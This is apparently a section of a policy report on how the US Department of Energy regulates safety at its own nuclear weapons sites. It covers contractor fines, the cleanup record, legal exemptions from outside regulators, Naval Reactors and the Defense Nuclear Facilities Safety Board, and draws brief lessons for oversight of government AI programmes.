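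The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 was meant to restore some of that incentive. It let DOE fine indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, originally up to $100,000 per violation per day, and made knowing and wilful violations a crime. In *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), DOE set conditional expiry dates for some of its rules but left out 10 CFR 830 and 835, partly because the indemnity system relies on them.

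The 1988 Act exempted seven contractors by name from the fines, including the University of California, which then ran Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear warheads. DOE extended the exemption to other non-profit educational institutions. It could still issue notices of violation to exempt contractors, but could not fine them. The argument for the exemption was that a university running a laboratory for a small fee, or none, might give up the contract rather than risk its own money. For new contracts, Congress replaced the exemption in 2005 with a cap that limits a non-profit's fines to the fees it earns under the contract in a year.

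Fines for breaking 10 CFR 851 came later, under a 2002 law. The original maximum was $70,000 per violation per day, according to FMLink's *DOE strengthens rules governing worker safety*. DOE can fine the contractor or cut its fee for a worker safety violation, but not both.

Enforcement relies heavily on contractors reporting their own violations. DOE's enforcement office investigates the more serious ones and can send a warning letter or recommend a formal notice, with or without a fine. At weapons sites, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme, issues the notice. After a worker at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina lost a thumb in August 2025, the contractor received the NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2026) just over a year later.

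Other cases have taken longer. In December 2024, DOE opened an investigation into unplanned radiation doses at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico (Department of Energy, *Notice of Intent to Investigate, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia*, 2024). The notice of violation followed on 16 October 2026 (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026).

DOE has more influence through the contract itself. It typically reimburses a contractor's costs and pays a fee on top, part of which depends on performance. The department can therefore punish a contractor quickly by reducing the fee, without proving a violation. But if the fee mainly rewards output, a manager who stops work for a safety problem costs the company money. DOE also needs the work done, and few organisations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory.

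### The record at four sites

The Fernald plant near Cincinnati made uranium metal for the weapons programme from the early 1950s to 1989. DOE knew in 1981 that uranium had contaminated private wells nearby, but the public did not find out until 1984, when it also learned that the plant had released nearly 300 pounds of uranium dust. Neighbours sued the contractor, and the government, which had indemnified it, settled for $78 million in 1989. The main cleanup ended in 2006 and cost about $4.4 billion.

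At Rocky Flats, near Denver, the contractor Rockwell International made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Department of Energy (DOE) officials already knew about some of the problems, having described some of the plant's waste facilities as "patently illegal" in an internal memo in 1986. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, which was less than DOE had paid it in bonuses for running the plant. Prosecutors charged no individuals at Rockwell or DOE.

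Hanford has 177 underground tanks with about 56 million gallons of waste from plutonium production. DOE lists 67 of the older, single-walled tanks as known or suspected to have leaked, and estimates that about a million gallons escaped into the ground. The first tanks date from the Second World War. Operators suspected a leak by the late 1950s, yet the AEC kept building single-walled tanks until 1964.

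The most recent of the four failures happened at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground store in New Mexico for waste contaminated with plutonium. On 14 February 2014 a drum from Los Alamos burst. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with nitrate salts and an organic cat litter, and the mixture heated up. The accident exposed 22 workers to small amounts of radioactive material, and the plant stopped putting waste underground for almost three years. DOE's investigators blamed both the contractors and the department's oversight. The NNSA cut the Los Alamos contractor's fee for the year by about 90 percent, a far heavier penalty than most fines.

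### The cleanup bill

DOE estimated its environmental liability at $539 billion as of 30 September 2025, three-quarters of its total liabilities, according to the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). Most of this is the expected cost of cleaning up after nuclear weapons production. The auditors accepted DOE's accounts except for parts of the estimate at four places, including Hanford and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. A December 2025 law requires DOE to publish every year the liability for each defence site under cleanup (U.S. Code, *Public statement of environmental liabilities*, 2025).

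The total liability is a poor measure of past negligence. It includes the future cost of closing facilities that are still in use, as the Treasury Department (2026) explains, and even a perfectly run reactor must eventually be dismantled. It also depends on the cleanup method. GAO estimated in a 2026 review that mixing Hanford's remaining low-activity waste into a cement-like grout could save up to $210 billion. Adopting that method could reduce DOE's liability by more than a third, even though its past conduct would be the same.

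### How much self-regulation explains

In *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, Rezendes (1998) told Congress that an advisory committee DOE set up in 1995 had called widespread contamination and the cost of cleanup "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed". It also concluded that officials had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny. The committee was partly right, but self-regulation was one of several overlapping causes of these problems.

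The people who built Hanford's first waste tanks during the war needed plutonium quickly and expected someone to find a permanent solution for the waste later. Wartime urgency doesn't explain why the AEC was still building tanks to the same design in the 1960s, when an outside regulator could at least have asked why it had not changed.

Secrecy itself sometimes caused harm. In December 1949, Hanford deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine-131 in a military experiment, compared with fewer than 20 in the Three Mile Island accident. The public found out about the experiment in 1986. A civilian regulator might have stopped it, but only if the military had told the regulator about it.

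Standards for waste disposal were low everywhere at the time. Congress did not pass the main federal law on hazardous waste until 1976, and private companies also dumped chemicals in the ground. Private uranium mills with AEC licences left behind so much radioactive waste that Congress had to set up a cleanup programme in 1978. The mills' record shows that a licence alone would not have kept the weapons sites clean, although the comparison is imperfect because the AEC was buying the uranium as well as licensing the mills.

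Rocky Flats is the best evidence against self-regulation. By the 1980s the country was not at war, the hazardous waste law was in force, and DOE's own staff knew about the violations, yet the department kept paying bonuses until outside investigators arrived. The evidence from Fernald is nearly as strong, because 1950s engineering doesn't explain the delay in warning people about their wells.

The 2014 accident at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant is harder to attribute to DOE's self-regulation. DOE had approved the safety basis, but New Mexico and the EPA already regulated parts of the plant's work, and neither caught the mistake Los Alamos made in packing its drums. An NRC inspector could also have missed it.

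### GAO's case against self-regulation

In 2008, GAO examined whether DOE's independent safety office could do its job. The office had no role in approving the safety bases of new facilities and did not have an accurate list of existing facilities. GAO's own survey found that 31 of the 205 facilities lacked a safety basis that met 2001 requirements, which contractors were supposed to meet by April 2003. One of the 31, an old laboratory building at Los Alamos, was still operating on a 1998 safety basis. The DNFSB had warned that the building's structure was not strong enough to contain radioactivity in an accident.

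The office had also not inspected 8 of the 22 sites with high-hazard facilities in the previous five years. Fines and warnings didn't always change behaviour. Nine of the 25 most common violations were at least as frequent in 2007 as in 2005. The public generally could not read the office's inspection reports on these sites.

DOE called the report "fundamentally flawed" and said GAO had judged the office against functions that GAO thought the office should have. The complaint is reasonable if the programme offices were doing the work well. GAO did not set out to assess all of DOE's safety management, and missing paperwork doesn't prove that a building is dangerous. The DNFSB, which knew the defence sites well, thought the existing oversight arrangement there was satisfactory.

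But a programme office cannot independently check itself, however good its engineers are. Government Executive's *GAO cites 'persistent safety problem' at nuclear weapons labs* (2007) reports that in 2007 GAO also found persistent safety problems at the weapons laboratories and questioned the NNSA's plan to rely more on contractors' own controls. The 2008 figures are old, and DOE has since fixed at least one of the problems by publishing many of the Office of Enterprise Assessments' reports online.

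### The evidence in DOE's favour

Radiation doses at DOE sites are low. In the 2025 fiscal year the department monitored more than 86,000 people at 34 sites, and nobody exceeded the federal limit of 5 rem a year, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Collective Radiation Dose Rises Across DOE Operations* (2026). The highest dose was 3.99 rem, almost double DOE's internal control level of 2 rem. The person who received it was at Los Alamos, where there was a release during work on a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material.

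About 17 percent of those monitored had a measurable dose, averaging roughly 0.06 rem each and totaling 942.3 person-rem. The NRC's annual limit is also 5 rem, and in its recent reports the equivalent average for workers at commercial power reactors has been around 0.1 rem. DOE's workers are therefore not obviously receiving higher doses than workers under the independent regulator.

The comparison is limited because the jobs are very different. Reactor workers get much of their dose from external radiation during refuelling and repairs, while plutonium workers mainly have to avoid breathing in dust. Many DOE employees also don't work near a reactor. The numbers are good evidence that DOE controls routine exposure, but we can't tell from them whether the NRC would have done better at the same sites.

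Injury rates also look good. During the 2010s, DOE's contractors reported about one recordable injury a year for every 100 full-time workers, compared with about three in private industry as a whole and well under one at commercial nuclear plants. Contractors report these injuries themselves, and DOE's inspector general found in 2004 that the department's injury data were inaccurate and incomplete.

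Neither set of figures measures the risk of a rare, severe accident, and there have been too few of those to compare. In 1961, a steam explosion at an Army reactor on the AEC's site in Idaho killed three operators. In 1964, an uncontrolled chain reaction killed a worker at a private, AEC-licensed uranium recovery plant in Rhode Island.

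## Defence exemptions and the state's immunity from outside regulators

Several legal barriers restrict outside regulation of DOE's nuclear sites, and removing one leaves the others in place. In 1992 Congress let states fine federal agencies for mishandling hazardous waste, but the NRC still had no power to license most of the plants that produced it.

### What the Atomic Energy Act leaves out

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 exempted the AEC's contractors from licensing. That exemption now covers DOE's contractors, except at the few kinds of facility listed in the 1974 Act. The 1954 Act also exempts reactors that the Defense Department acquires or uses for military purposes. Neither exemption requires anyone to show that a particular reactor is secret or urgently needed, and neither has an end date.

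DOE once claimed that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also exempted its weapons plants from the main federal law on hazardous waste, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. The 1976 law does not apply where it is inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. DOE read this as a complete exemption, even for ordinary chemical waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought DOE had to show a specific conflict each time.

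The Department of Justice sided with the EPA. Its *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) concluded that the waste law applied to DOE, but that DOE was exempt from a rule if, for example, following it would reveal secret weapons data or prevent authorised nuclear work. A state also couldn't shut a DOE plant by refusing a permit over a rule that conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act.

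A federal court reached a similar result two months later. Two environmental groups had sued DOE over the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes parts for nuclear weapons and was leaking pollutants such as mercury into streams and groundwater. Tennessee joined the case. DOE argued that the Atomic Energy Act barred state regulation, gave DOE the job of setting waste standards, and protected information that the waste law would make public.

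Judge Robert Taylor rejected all three arguments in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984). Y-12 was already subject to state rules under other environmental laws, and DOE's power to set its own standards was not exclusive. DOE had offered no evidence that a waste permit would reveal secrets. If it had a security problem, it could ask the president for an exemption, which it apparently had not done.

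The consequences for DOE were still light. It kept control of its radioactive waste. Taylor found that DOE had no hazardous waste permit, and no valid permit for more than 200 pipes that discharged into a creek, but he ordered it only to apply for them. He imposed no fine, partly because Y-12 was "unique and essential" to the country's nuclear defence, an argument that a private chemical company could rarely use.

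### Sovereign immunity and the Fernald fine

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue or fine a government unless it has consented by law. This rule became an obstacle for Ohio after it sued DOE in 1986 over pollution from the Fernald uranium plant. DOE accepted that it needed the same permits as any other polluter. The two sides settled most of the dispute, but not whether Ohio could fine DOE for past violations.

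The Supreme Court ruled in *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992) that the state could not fine the department for past violations of the Clean Water Act and the federal hazardous waste law. Justice David Souter distinguished coercive fines, which force an agency to obey a court order and stop when it complies, from punitive fines, which punish past violations. Congress had clearly consented to coercive fines, but not to punitive ones. For example, the penalty sections of both laws applied to any "person", and the general definitions of that word included states and cities but not the United States.

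Ohio argued that federal sites would not obey the law without the threat of punishment. Souter replied that coercive fines could become just as expensive as punitive ones, and that a judge could jail officials who defied an order. That is a good answer once an agency is in court, but an agency that expects to pay nothing for past pollution has less reason to obey the law before someone sues. Souter conceded that some agencies might break the law for this reason. Justice Byron White, who dissented in part with two colleagues, pointed out that federal facilities already violated the Clean Water Act more often than private industry did.

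Congress responded within six months by passing the Federal Facility Compliance Act. The amended waste law now waives the federal government's immunity from fines "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive". Federal employees don't have to pay civil fines for their official work, but prosecutors can charge them with crimes, though not the agency itself.

Congress gave DOE special terms for "mixed" waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. DOE had three years before it could be fined for storing this waste illegally, and after that it could avoid fines by following an approved treatment plan and the order enforcing it. This was reasonable because DOE had few places to treat mixed waste. Congress also did not overturn the Clean Water Act half of the Fernald ruling, so states gained the power to punish federal agencies for improper waste storage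 but not for past water pollution.

### State laws that single out federal sites

Under the constitutional doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly, or treat the government or its contractors worse than others, unless Congress clearly allows it. These limits apply even when the state isn't trying to fine anyone.

In 2018 Washington State made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford to claim compensation for illness. Duff explains in *Justices overturn Washington workers' compensation law* that the law was meant to help people who had become ill from cleaning up nuclear waste. The federal government sued because the law raised its costs. Washington relied on Congress's permission for states to apply their compensation laws to federal land.

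In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the state. Congress had permitted states to apply their workers' compensation laws on federal land, but that permission could be read as covering only laws that applied to everyone, and Washington's law applied only to people working for the United States. The state had already replaced it with a law not limited to federal work at Hanford.

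The replacement shows that a state wanting to regulate AI training at DOE laboratories would do better to write a law for all large developers than one for the laboratories alone. But even a general law could not regulate the government directly without Congress's consent.

### Why one agency rarely sues another

The EPA and DOE both answer to the president. The Justice Department has long argued that the president should therefore settle their disputes, and that courts should hear only disputes between genuine opponents. In the 1980s this meant the EPA could not force another federal agency to clean up. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Environmental Laws at Federal Facilities* found that the Justice Department had "severely limited" the EPA, which could not take an agency to court or issue an order without that agency's consent.

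The argument even affected the NRC, which is supposed to be independent. The Air Force needs NRC permission to use some radioactive materials, although its reactors are exempt from licensing. In 1989 the Air Force asked whether the NRC could constitutionally fine it. The NRC could find a violation, but the Department of Justice (1989) answered that only the attorney general could enforce a fine, so the two agencies should settle a dispute over payment inside the executive branch.

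In another opinion, the Department of Justice said that no court had agreed to hear a dispute between two agencies whose heads the president could dismiss at will. An agency whose head is legally protected from dismissal may have a better chance of being heard. A president with more control over both the developer and the regulator can more easily end a safety dispute in the developer's favour.

Congress can give a regulator some power over other agencies without letting it sue them. Since 1992 the EPA has had the power to issue waste orders against other agencies, and it must do so whenever it would against anyone else. An agency that receives an order can discuss it with the EPA's head before it becomes final. The Department of Justice's *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* later concluded that the EPA could also fine agencies under the Clean Air Act,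 and that the Constitution did not prevent this.

Citizens can sue when one agency can't sue another, as they did over Y-12, but this may be getting harder. *Trump DOJ Asks Court for Executive Veto Over Citizen Clean Air Lawsuits* (Environmental Protection Network, June 2026) reported that the Justice Department had asked a court to dismiss a suit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, over gas turbines that power a data centre for xAI. The Environmental Protection Network, which opposes the move, says it would let the government end citizen suits that conflict with its political priorities. The federal government already controls whether its agencies sue polluters. If it could also stop citizens from suing, only the states would be left to enforce the law.

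### Secrecy at Groom Lake

In the 1990s, former workers at a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, popularly known as Area 51, and the widow of another worker sued the Air Force and, in a separate suit, the EPA. The workers said the open burning of hazardous waste had poisoned them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998).

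The Air Force relied on the state secrets privilege, a rule of evidence that lets the government withhold military secrets from a court case. Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed it for ten kinds of information, including the site's missions, its budget and "security sensitive environmental data". The Air Force argued that even harmless facts could help an enemy if pieced together. As a result, the workers couldn't prove that the site had any hazardous waste, and the judge ended the case.

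The appeal court agreed in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), after reading the Air Force's classified explanations in private. The workers could not read them or reply. Judge Pamela Rymer called this "understandably frustrating" but wrote that "this is not a normal case". The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

The suit against the EPA achieved more. The EPA inspected the site between December 1994 and March 1995, as federal law required, but only after the workers sued. The Air Force gave the EPA an inventory of the site's waste, and Nevada officials with security clearances could see the inspection report. The two agencies also agreed to keep following the waste law at the site. Outsiders with clearances can therefore inspect even a secret place, although the public can't check what they find.

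The workers objected that the same team of Justice Department lawyers was defending both the EPA and the Air Force while the EPA was inspecting the Air Force. The appeal court saw no reason to remove the lawyers, since neither agency had complained and the workers were not the lawyers' clients. The ruling may have been sound as legal ethics, but it did little to guard against collusion between the two agencies.

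### Limited and open exemptions

The trial judge in the EPA case ruled that the inspection report had to be made public unless the president granted an exemption. President Clinton granted one in September 1995, covering only rules that would require the Air Force to disclose classified information. Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, explained that he wanted to remove any uncertainty left by the ruling, but did not accept that the waste law would otherwise require disclosing secrets.

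Clinton's exemption was much narrower than the Atomic Energy Act's exclusion of whole classes of reactors. The two differ mainly in who decides and what the decision-maker has to show.

| Barrier | Who decides | Required finding | Duration | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act exclusion | Congress, for a whole class of facilities | None for each facility | No end date | Nobody has to be told about each facility |
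| Presidential waste exemption | The president | "Paramount interest of the United States" | Up to one year, renewable | Congress every January, until this duty ended in May 2000 |
| State secrets privilege | The head of the department, subject to a judge's approval | Reasonable danger of exposing military secrets | The lawsuit | The judge, in private |

The waste law also bars the president from exempting a site on the grounds that it lacks the money to comply, unless he has asked Congress for the money and Congress has refused. This stops a department from underfunding safety and then citing the shortage as an excuse. Several AI laws simply exclude national security work, with none of these limits.

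Even so, a president can use a limited exemption broadly. In 1980, President Carter exempted Fort Allen, a military base in Puerto Rico, from the waste law and other environmental laws altogether. Renewal can also become routine. The White House (2003) was still renewing the Groom Lake exemption in nearly the same words eight years after Clinton first granted it.

An exemption can decide a lawsuit. In 2023 the Oregon Natural Desert Association sued the Air Force for releasing chaff and flares, which fighter jets drop to confuse missiles, into waterways without a permit. Trump's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026) exempted the training in three states from most Clean Water Act requirements for a year from 20 April, and named the lawsuit. Craig Johnston, an environmental law professor, said in OPB's *President Trump OKs supersonic jets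 over Owyhee desert* (2026) that the suit had become "almost impossible to win". The association dropped it in May, according to the Department of Justice's *Challenge Dropped to Air Force's Fighter Jet Training Operations in Eastern Oregon* (2026).

The exemption met the law's formal conditions. The president made the decision, published it and set an end date. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said only that excessive regulation threatened the Air Force's effectiveness, and gave no example of training that the water rules had prevented. A better law would also require the president to give detailed reasons, in secret if necessary, to someone outside the executive branch. The duty to report waste exemptions to Congress came close to this before it lapsed.

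### Naval Reactors

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, is the best counterexample to the case against self-regulation. It belongs to both the Navy and the NNSA, and is responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers from design to disposal. It writes and enforces its own safety rules, and neither the NRC nor the DNFSB has authority over it.

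President Reagan set out these powers in Executive Order 12344 in February 1982, as Admiral Hyman Rickover retired after more than 30 years in charge. The order gives the director an eight-year term and direct access to the secretaries of both departments. A 1984 law keeps the order in force until another law changes it, so a later president cannot cancel it alone.

The director has unusually complete authority. The programme's representatives at laboratories and shipyards report to its headquarters rather than to local managers. Rickover personally interviewed candidates for the nuclear officer corps, and his successors did the same. A director serving an eight-year term is also likely to still be in the job when design problems appear, whereas many political appointees leave within two or three years.

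By the programme's own account, its ships have travelled more than 170 million miles without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. That excellent record does not count the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy thought a burst pipe was the most likely cause, but the reactor had shut down and the crew could not restore power in time to save the ship. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

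Internal checks also missed misconduct. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors over a cheating ring that had gone undetected for at least seven years at a nuclear training site in South Carolina. Rickover himself received a formal censure in 1985 for accepting gifts worth tens of thousands of dollars from General Dynamics, a submarine builder. His long tenure gave him the experience and authority to resist pressure but also made him hard to control.

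Military self-regulation alone doesn't explain the US Navy's good record. The Army reactor that exploded in Idaho in 1961 was also exempt from licensing. That same year, a coolant leak on the Soviet submarine K-19 exposed eight of its crew to radiation that killed them within weeks. The Soviet navy had at least as much secrecy and freedom from outside regulators as the American one, and it had several other serious reactor accidents.

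Naval Reactors has also accepted more outside review than the law required. It submits new reactor designs to the NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, although it doesn't need a licence. GAO examined its laboratories and training sites in 1991 and judged their environmental, health and safety practices adequate. The Navy also faced less welcome scrutiny in court. In 1993 a federal judge stopped it from sending used fuel to Idaho until the government had studied the environmental effects. A 1995 settlement with the state set a 2035 deadline for removing most of that fuel.

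### Which conditions another programme could copy

A government training its own AI models could copy much of the structure without having to publish secrets. Congress could give a technically qualified director a fixed eight-year term, make that person responsible for a model from training to retirement, and protect the arrangement by law. It could also require reviewers with security clearances to examine each model before release.

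Other conditions are much harder to reproduce. Naval Reactors has spent seven decades mostly improving one kind of reactor, cooled by pressurised water. Its engineers can draw on experience with similar machines, and each new class of ship takes years to build. Frontier AI changes much faster, so an AI director would repeatedly have to judge systems unlike earlier ones.

The Navy also has its own strong reasons to avoid accidents. Its crews live within metres of the reactors, and its ships need foreign governments' permission to enter their ports. A serious radioactive release could lead many of those governments to refuse. An AI laboratory's staff face no comparable personal danger from most misuse of their model, and a classified model needs no foreign government's permission to operate.

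Outside review is the part of the Naval Reactors arrangement that an AI programme could copy most easily, but it would also be the first part that could easily be dropped. Naval Reactors can ignore the NRC's advice on a design, and it listens partly to protect the reputation for caution it has built over decades. A new AI programme under pressure to beat China would have no such reputation, so its reviewers would need a legal right to see the model and enough time to test it.

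## How the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees by advice

The DNFSB cannot give DOE orders or fine it, but for most of three decades DOE gave the board nearly all the information it asked for. Since the start of 2025 the board has lost all but one of its members, and in 2026 DOE began refusing its requests.

### Why Congress created an adviser

Congress created the board in September 1988. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), Cold War urgency had put weapons production ahead of safety. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then led lawmakers to doubt that DOE could keep its weapons plants safe without outside oversight. GAO adds that Congress may have been acknowledging that DOE's internal overseers would trade off safety against production.

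The law suggests why Congress limited the board to giving advice. The board's mission is to inform the Secretary of Energy "as operator and regulator" of the defence sites, in the words of Counsel Stack's *Mission and functions of Board*. A board that could give orders would have taken over the Secretary's role as regulator. The law also has a special procedure for cases where a safety recommendation would interfere with the yearly requirements for the weapons stockpile, which suggests that Congress did not want outsiders to be able to stop weapons production.

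The Board relies on expertise and publicity. The president appoints five "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", subject to Senate approval, and no more than three may belong to one party. They publish their recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy has to answer in writing.

The agency has about 110 staff to oversee about 100 facilities at ten sites. Its budget was $42 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Resident inspectors work at five of the sites: Hanford, Los Alamos, Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. They write weekly reports, which the agency puts on its website. Other engineers write monthly reports on the sites without resident inspectors.

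The board's one binding power is to require the Secretary to report on a safety question by a certain date. In the 2024 fiscal year it sent DOE 20 letters with technical reports, and required a reply to 10 of them. One concerned a plutonium plant under construction at Savannah River. The designers had assumed that workers would see or smell a spill or fire and get out before they received any radiation dose. The board pointed out that DOE's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and asked for a report and a briefing.

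### The steps of a recommendation

The board saves formal recommendations for larger problems. The most recent, in January 2024, was about moving radioactive material around the Los Alamos site, where the safety analysis had left out accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff.

U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft with its evidence, and the Secretary has 30 days to comment.
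2. The board sends the final version and publishes it, and the public has 30 days to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part, and publishes the answer. The board can allow another 45 days.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board either reaffirms or revises the recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
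5. For whatever the Secretary accepts, DOE writes an implementation plan within 90 days and carries it out within a year. If the work takes longer, the Secretary has to tell Congress why.

Even without extensions, an accepted recommendation can therefore take about a year and a half from draft to finished work. The first step, which Congress added in 2013, lets DOE correct mistakes, but also lets it argue for a weaker version before the public sees anything.

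The Secretary can also decide that a recommendation is impracticable because of budget limits, or that it would affect stockpile requirements, and must then report this to the president and Congress. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health, the president decides instead of the Secretary. The board reports to Congress every year on the remaining safety problems, but nobody outside the executive branch can make DOE act on a recommendation.

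### An accepted recommendation and a rejected one

In Recommendation 2020-1, the board found that DOE's safety rules lacked the requirements needed to protect workers and the public consistently. DOE drew up an implementation plan, and the plan's main product was a new order on how contractors and officials should prepare each facility's safety basis. Experts from the department, the board and industry helped draft the order.

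DOE has never issued the order. It had promised the order and a related standard by 27 December 2024, and a revised standard on hazard categories by June 2025. In May 2025 it told the board that it could not give new dates until it better understood the changes under way in the department. Lee (2026), the board's last remaining member, reported to Congress in January that DOE had issued none of the three, and that was still true in July. DOE commits to a plan when it accepts a recommendation, but the board cannot enforce the plan.

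Recommendation 2019-2 concerned the Savannah River facilities that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear warheads. The board feared that a severe accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose people working nearby to large doses of radiation. DOE rejected the recommendation. The board suspected that DOE might have done so because most of the likely victims were its own employees and contractors, whom DOE did not then accept as part of the "public" that the board was supposed to protect. *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020) found that the department's official report on the subject avoided that question.

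After DOE rejected its formal advice, the board required the department in October 2023 to report every year on its progress in upgrading the tritium facilities' safety systems. This kept attention on the problem for a while, but DOE missed the report due in April 2026.

### Order 140.1 and the right to information

The board can only advise on what its staff can see. The 1988 law gave it "ready access" to whatever facilities, people and information "the Board considers necessary". In 2018, DOE tried for the first time to decide for itself what access the board needed.

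The year before, the directors of the national laboratories had complained that DOE was letting the board act as the de facto regulator of all its operations, including those unrelated to defence. They had a point about the blurred roles, because DOE's own manual on dealing with the board said that the board could accept or reject DOE's implementation plans, a power the law does not give it.

In May 2018 DOE replaced the manual with Order 140.1, having shown the board's chairman a draft only 18 days earlier. The new order went much further than correcting the manual:

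- It left out the words "as the Board considers necessary", so that DOE would decide what the board needed.
- It let DOE withhold drafts and records of internal deliberations.
- It exempted facilities in Hazard Category 3 and below, the least dangerous ones.
- It defined the public as people outside the site boundary, which excluded DOE's workers.

The last change reversed a long practice. Since 1990 the board had issued at least seven recommendations on worker safety, and DOE had accepted them all without questioning the board's authority. NNSA also stopped letting the board's staff attend the closed part of its explosive safety evaluations at Pantex, which they had observed since the 1990s.

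Then Energy Secretary Rick Perry insisted that the order did not hinder the board. In October 2020 GAO concluded that several of the order's provisions conflicted with the law in force in 2018. Congress had already amended that law in December 2019. It replaced "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access", applied this to facilities of every hazard category, and added the protection of workers to the board's mission. It also barred the board from publishing deliberative information received from DOE, a rule that would have little purpose if DOE could withhold all such information. DOE issued a revised order, 140.1A, in June 2020.

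The amended law, reproduced on FindLaw, lets the Secretary refuse information only to a person who has no security clearance or who "does not need such access" for their duties. The Secretary must put the refusal in writing, and the Secretary and the Board must both report refusals to Congress every January and July.

GAO warned that DOE could still read the clause about a person's duties broadly enough to withhold information that the board had long received. It recommended a written agreement, and the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplement that June. The two documents covered the board's access to sites, people, databases and draft safety rules.

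### Four empty seats

The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It has not been full since 2017, and it first lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024. It lost its quorum again on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left on 18 October. The only remaining member was Patricia Lee, a radiation protection specialist whose term ends in October 2027.

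Slow appointments are part of the problem. Summers and Lee each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so Lee had lost nearly two years of hers before she was sworn in.

Congress unintentionally made the shortage worse. Reviews in 2018 found that feuding among members was damaging the agency. Congress responded by generally preventing members from staying on after their terms, so that uncooperative ones would have to leave. The rule has an exception for a member whose departure would cost the board its quorum, but Summers couldn't use it because the board had already lost its quorum.

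The board sent the White House a list of possible nominees, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). As of October 2025, President Trump had nominated nobody since returning to office, Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported. Summers was still fairly hopeful. In ExchangeMonitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog’s future*, he described "strong indications" of support from the administration, which had asked for a larger budget for the board. But *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a briefing by the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, said the White House had still not nominated enough members.

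Without a quorum, the board cannot issue recommendations or hold hearings. According to GAO's 2025 report, after a year without a quorum the agency can essentially give only non-binding advice. The board reached that point on 31 January 2026. Before he left, Summers delegated the power to set reporting requirements to senior staff, but DOE can now question whether those requirements are binding.

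Some DOE officials have cited the board's lack of a quorum to explain why the department left requests unanswered. In a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright on 29 April 2026, the DNFSB (2026) replied that the law requires DOE to cooperate whether or not the board has a quorum. The excuse is particularly weak for an annual report on how DOE prevents accidental nuclear chain reactions, which DOE failed to deliver by the January 2026 deadline. The board had demanded that report in January 2022, when it still had three members. DOE officials also told GAO in 2025 that the board's status made no difference to their daily dealings with it.

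### The March 2026 memorandum

The access problems began with delays. In 2025 the board's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at PULSE, an underground laboratory in Nevada where NNSA does experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. NNSA's leaders were considering an exemption from DOE's requirements for fire suppression and for protecting people underground. NNSA's own expert analysis had found that an exemption was not technically justifiable, but its leaders conditionally approved one while the board was still waiting to do its review.

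On 10 March 2026, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, senior officials at NNSA and DOE's cleanup office, sent new instructions to field managers. The instructions told staff not to provide information if they thought a request might exceed the board's authority, but to send the request to headquarters and DOE's lawyers first. The new instructions overrode any existing orders that conflicted with them.

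McConnell and Sosson acknowledged that DOE had to cooperate with the board, but gave several reasons to limit what the board could see. They said that the board could review only safety standards already in force, so DOE should not share drafts or internal deliberations. They also pointed out that the board has no authority over non-nuclear or civilian facilities, and that the law excludes nuclear weapons safety from its functions.

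DOE's best argument is about facilities. Not every building at a weapons site is a defence nuclear facility, and DOE can reasonably object if the board starts examining ordinary offices. But the law lets the board decide what information it needs, and a report on a shared power supply or fire service may be relevant to safety at a nuclear building next door.

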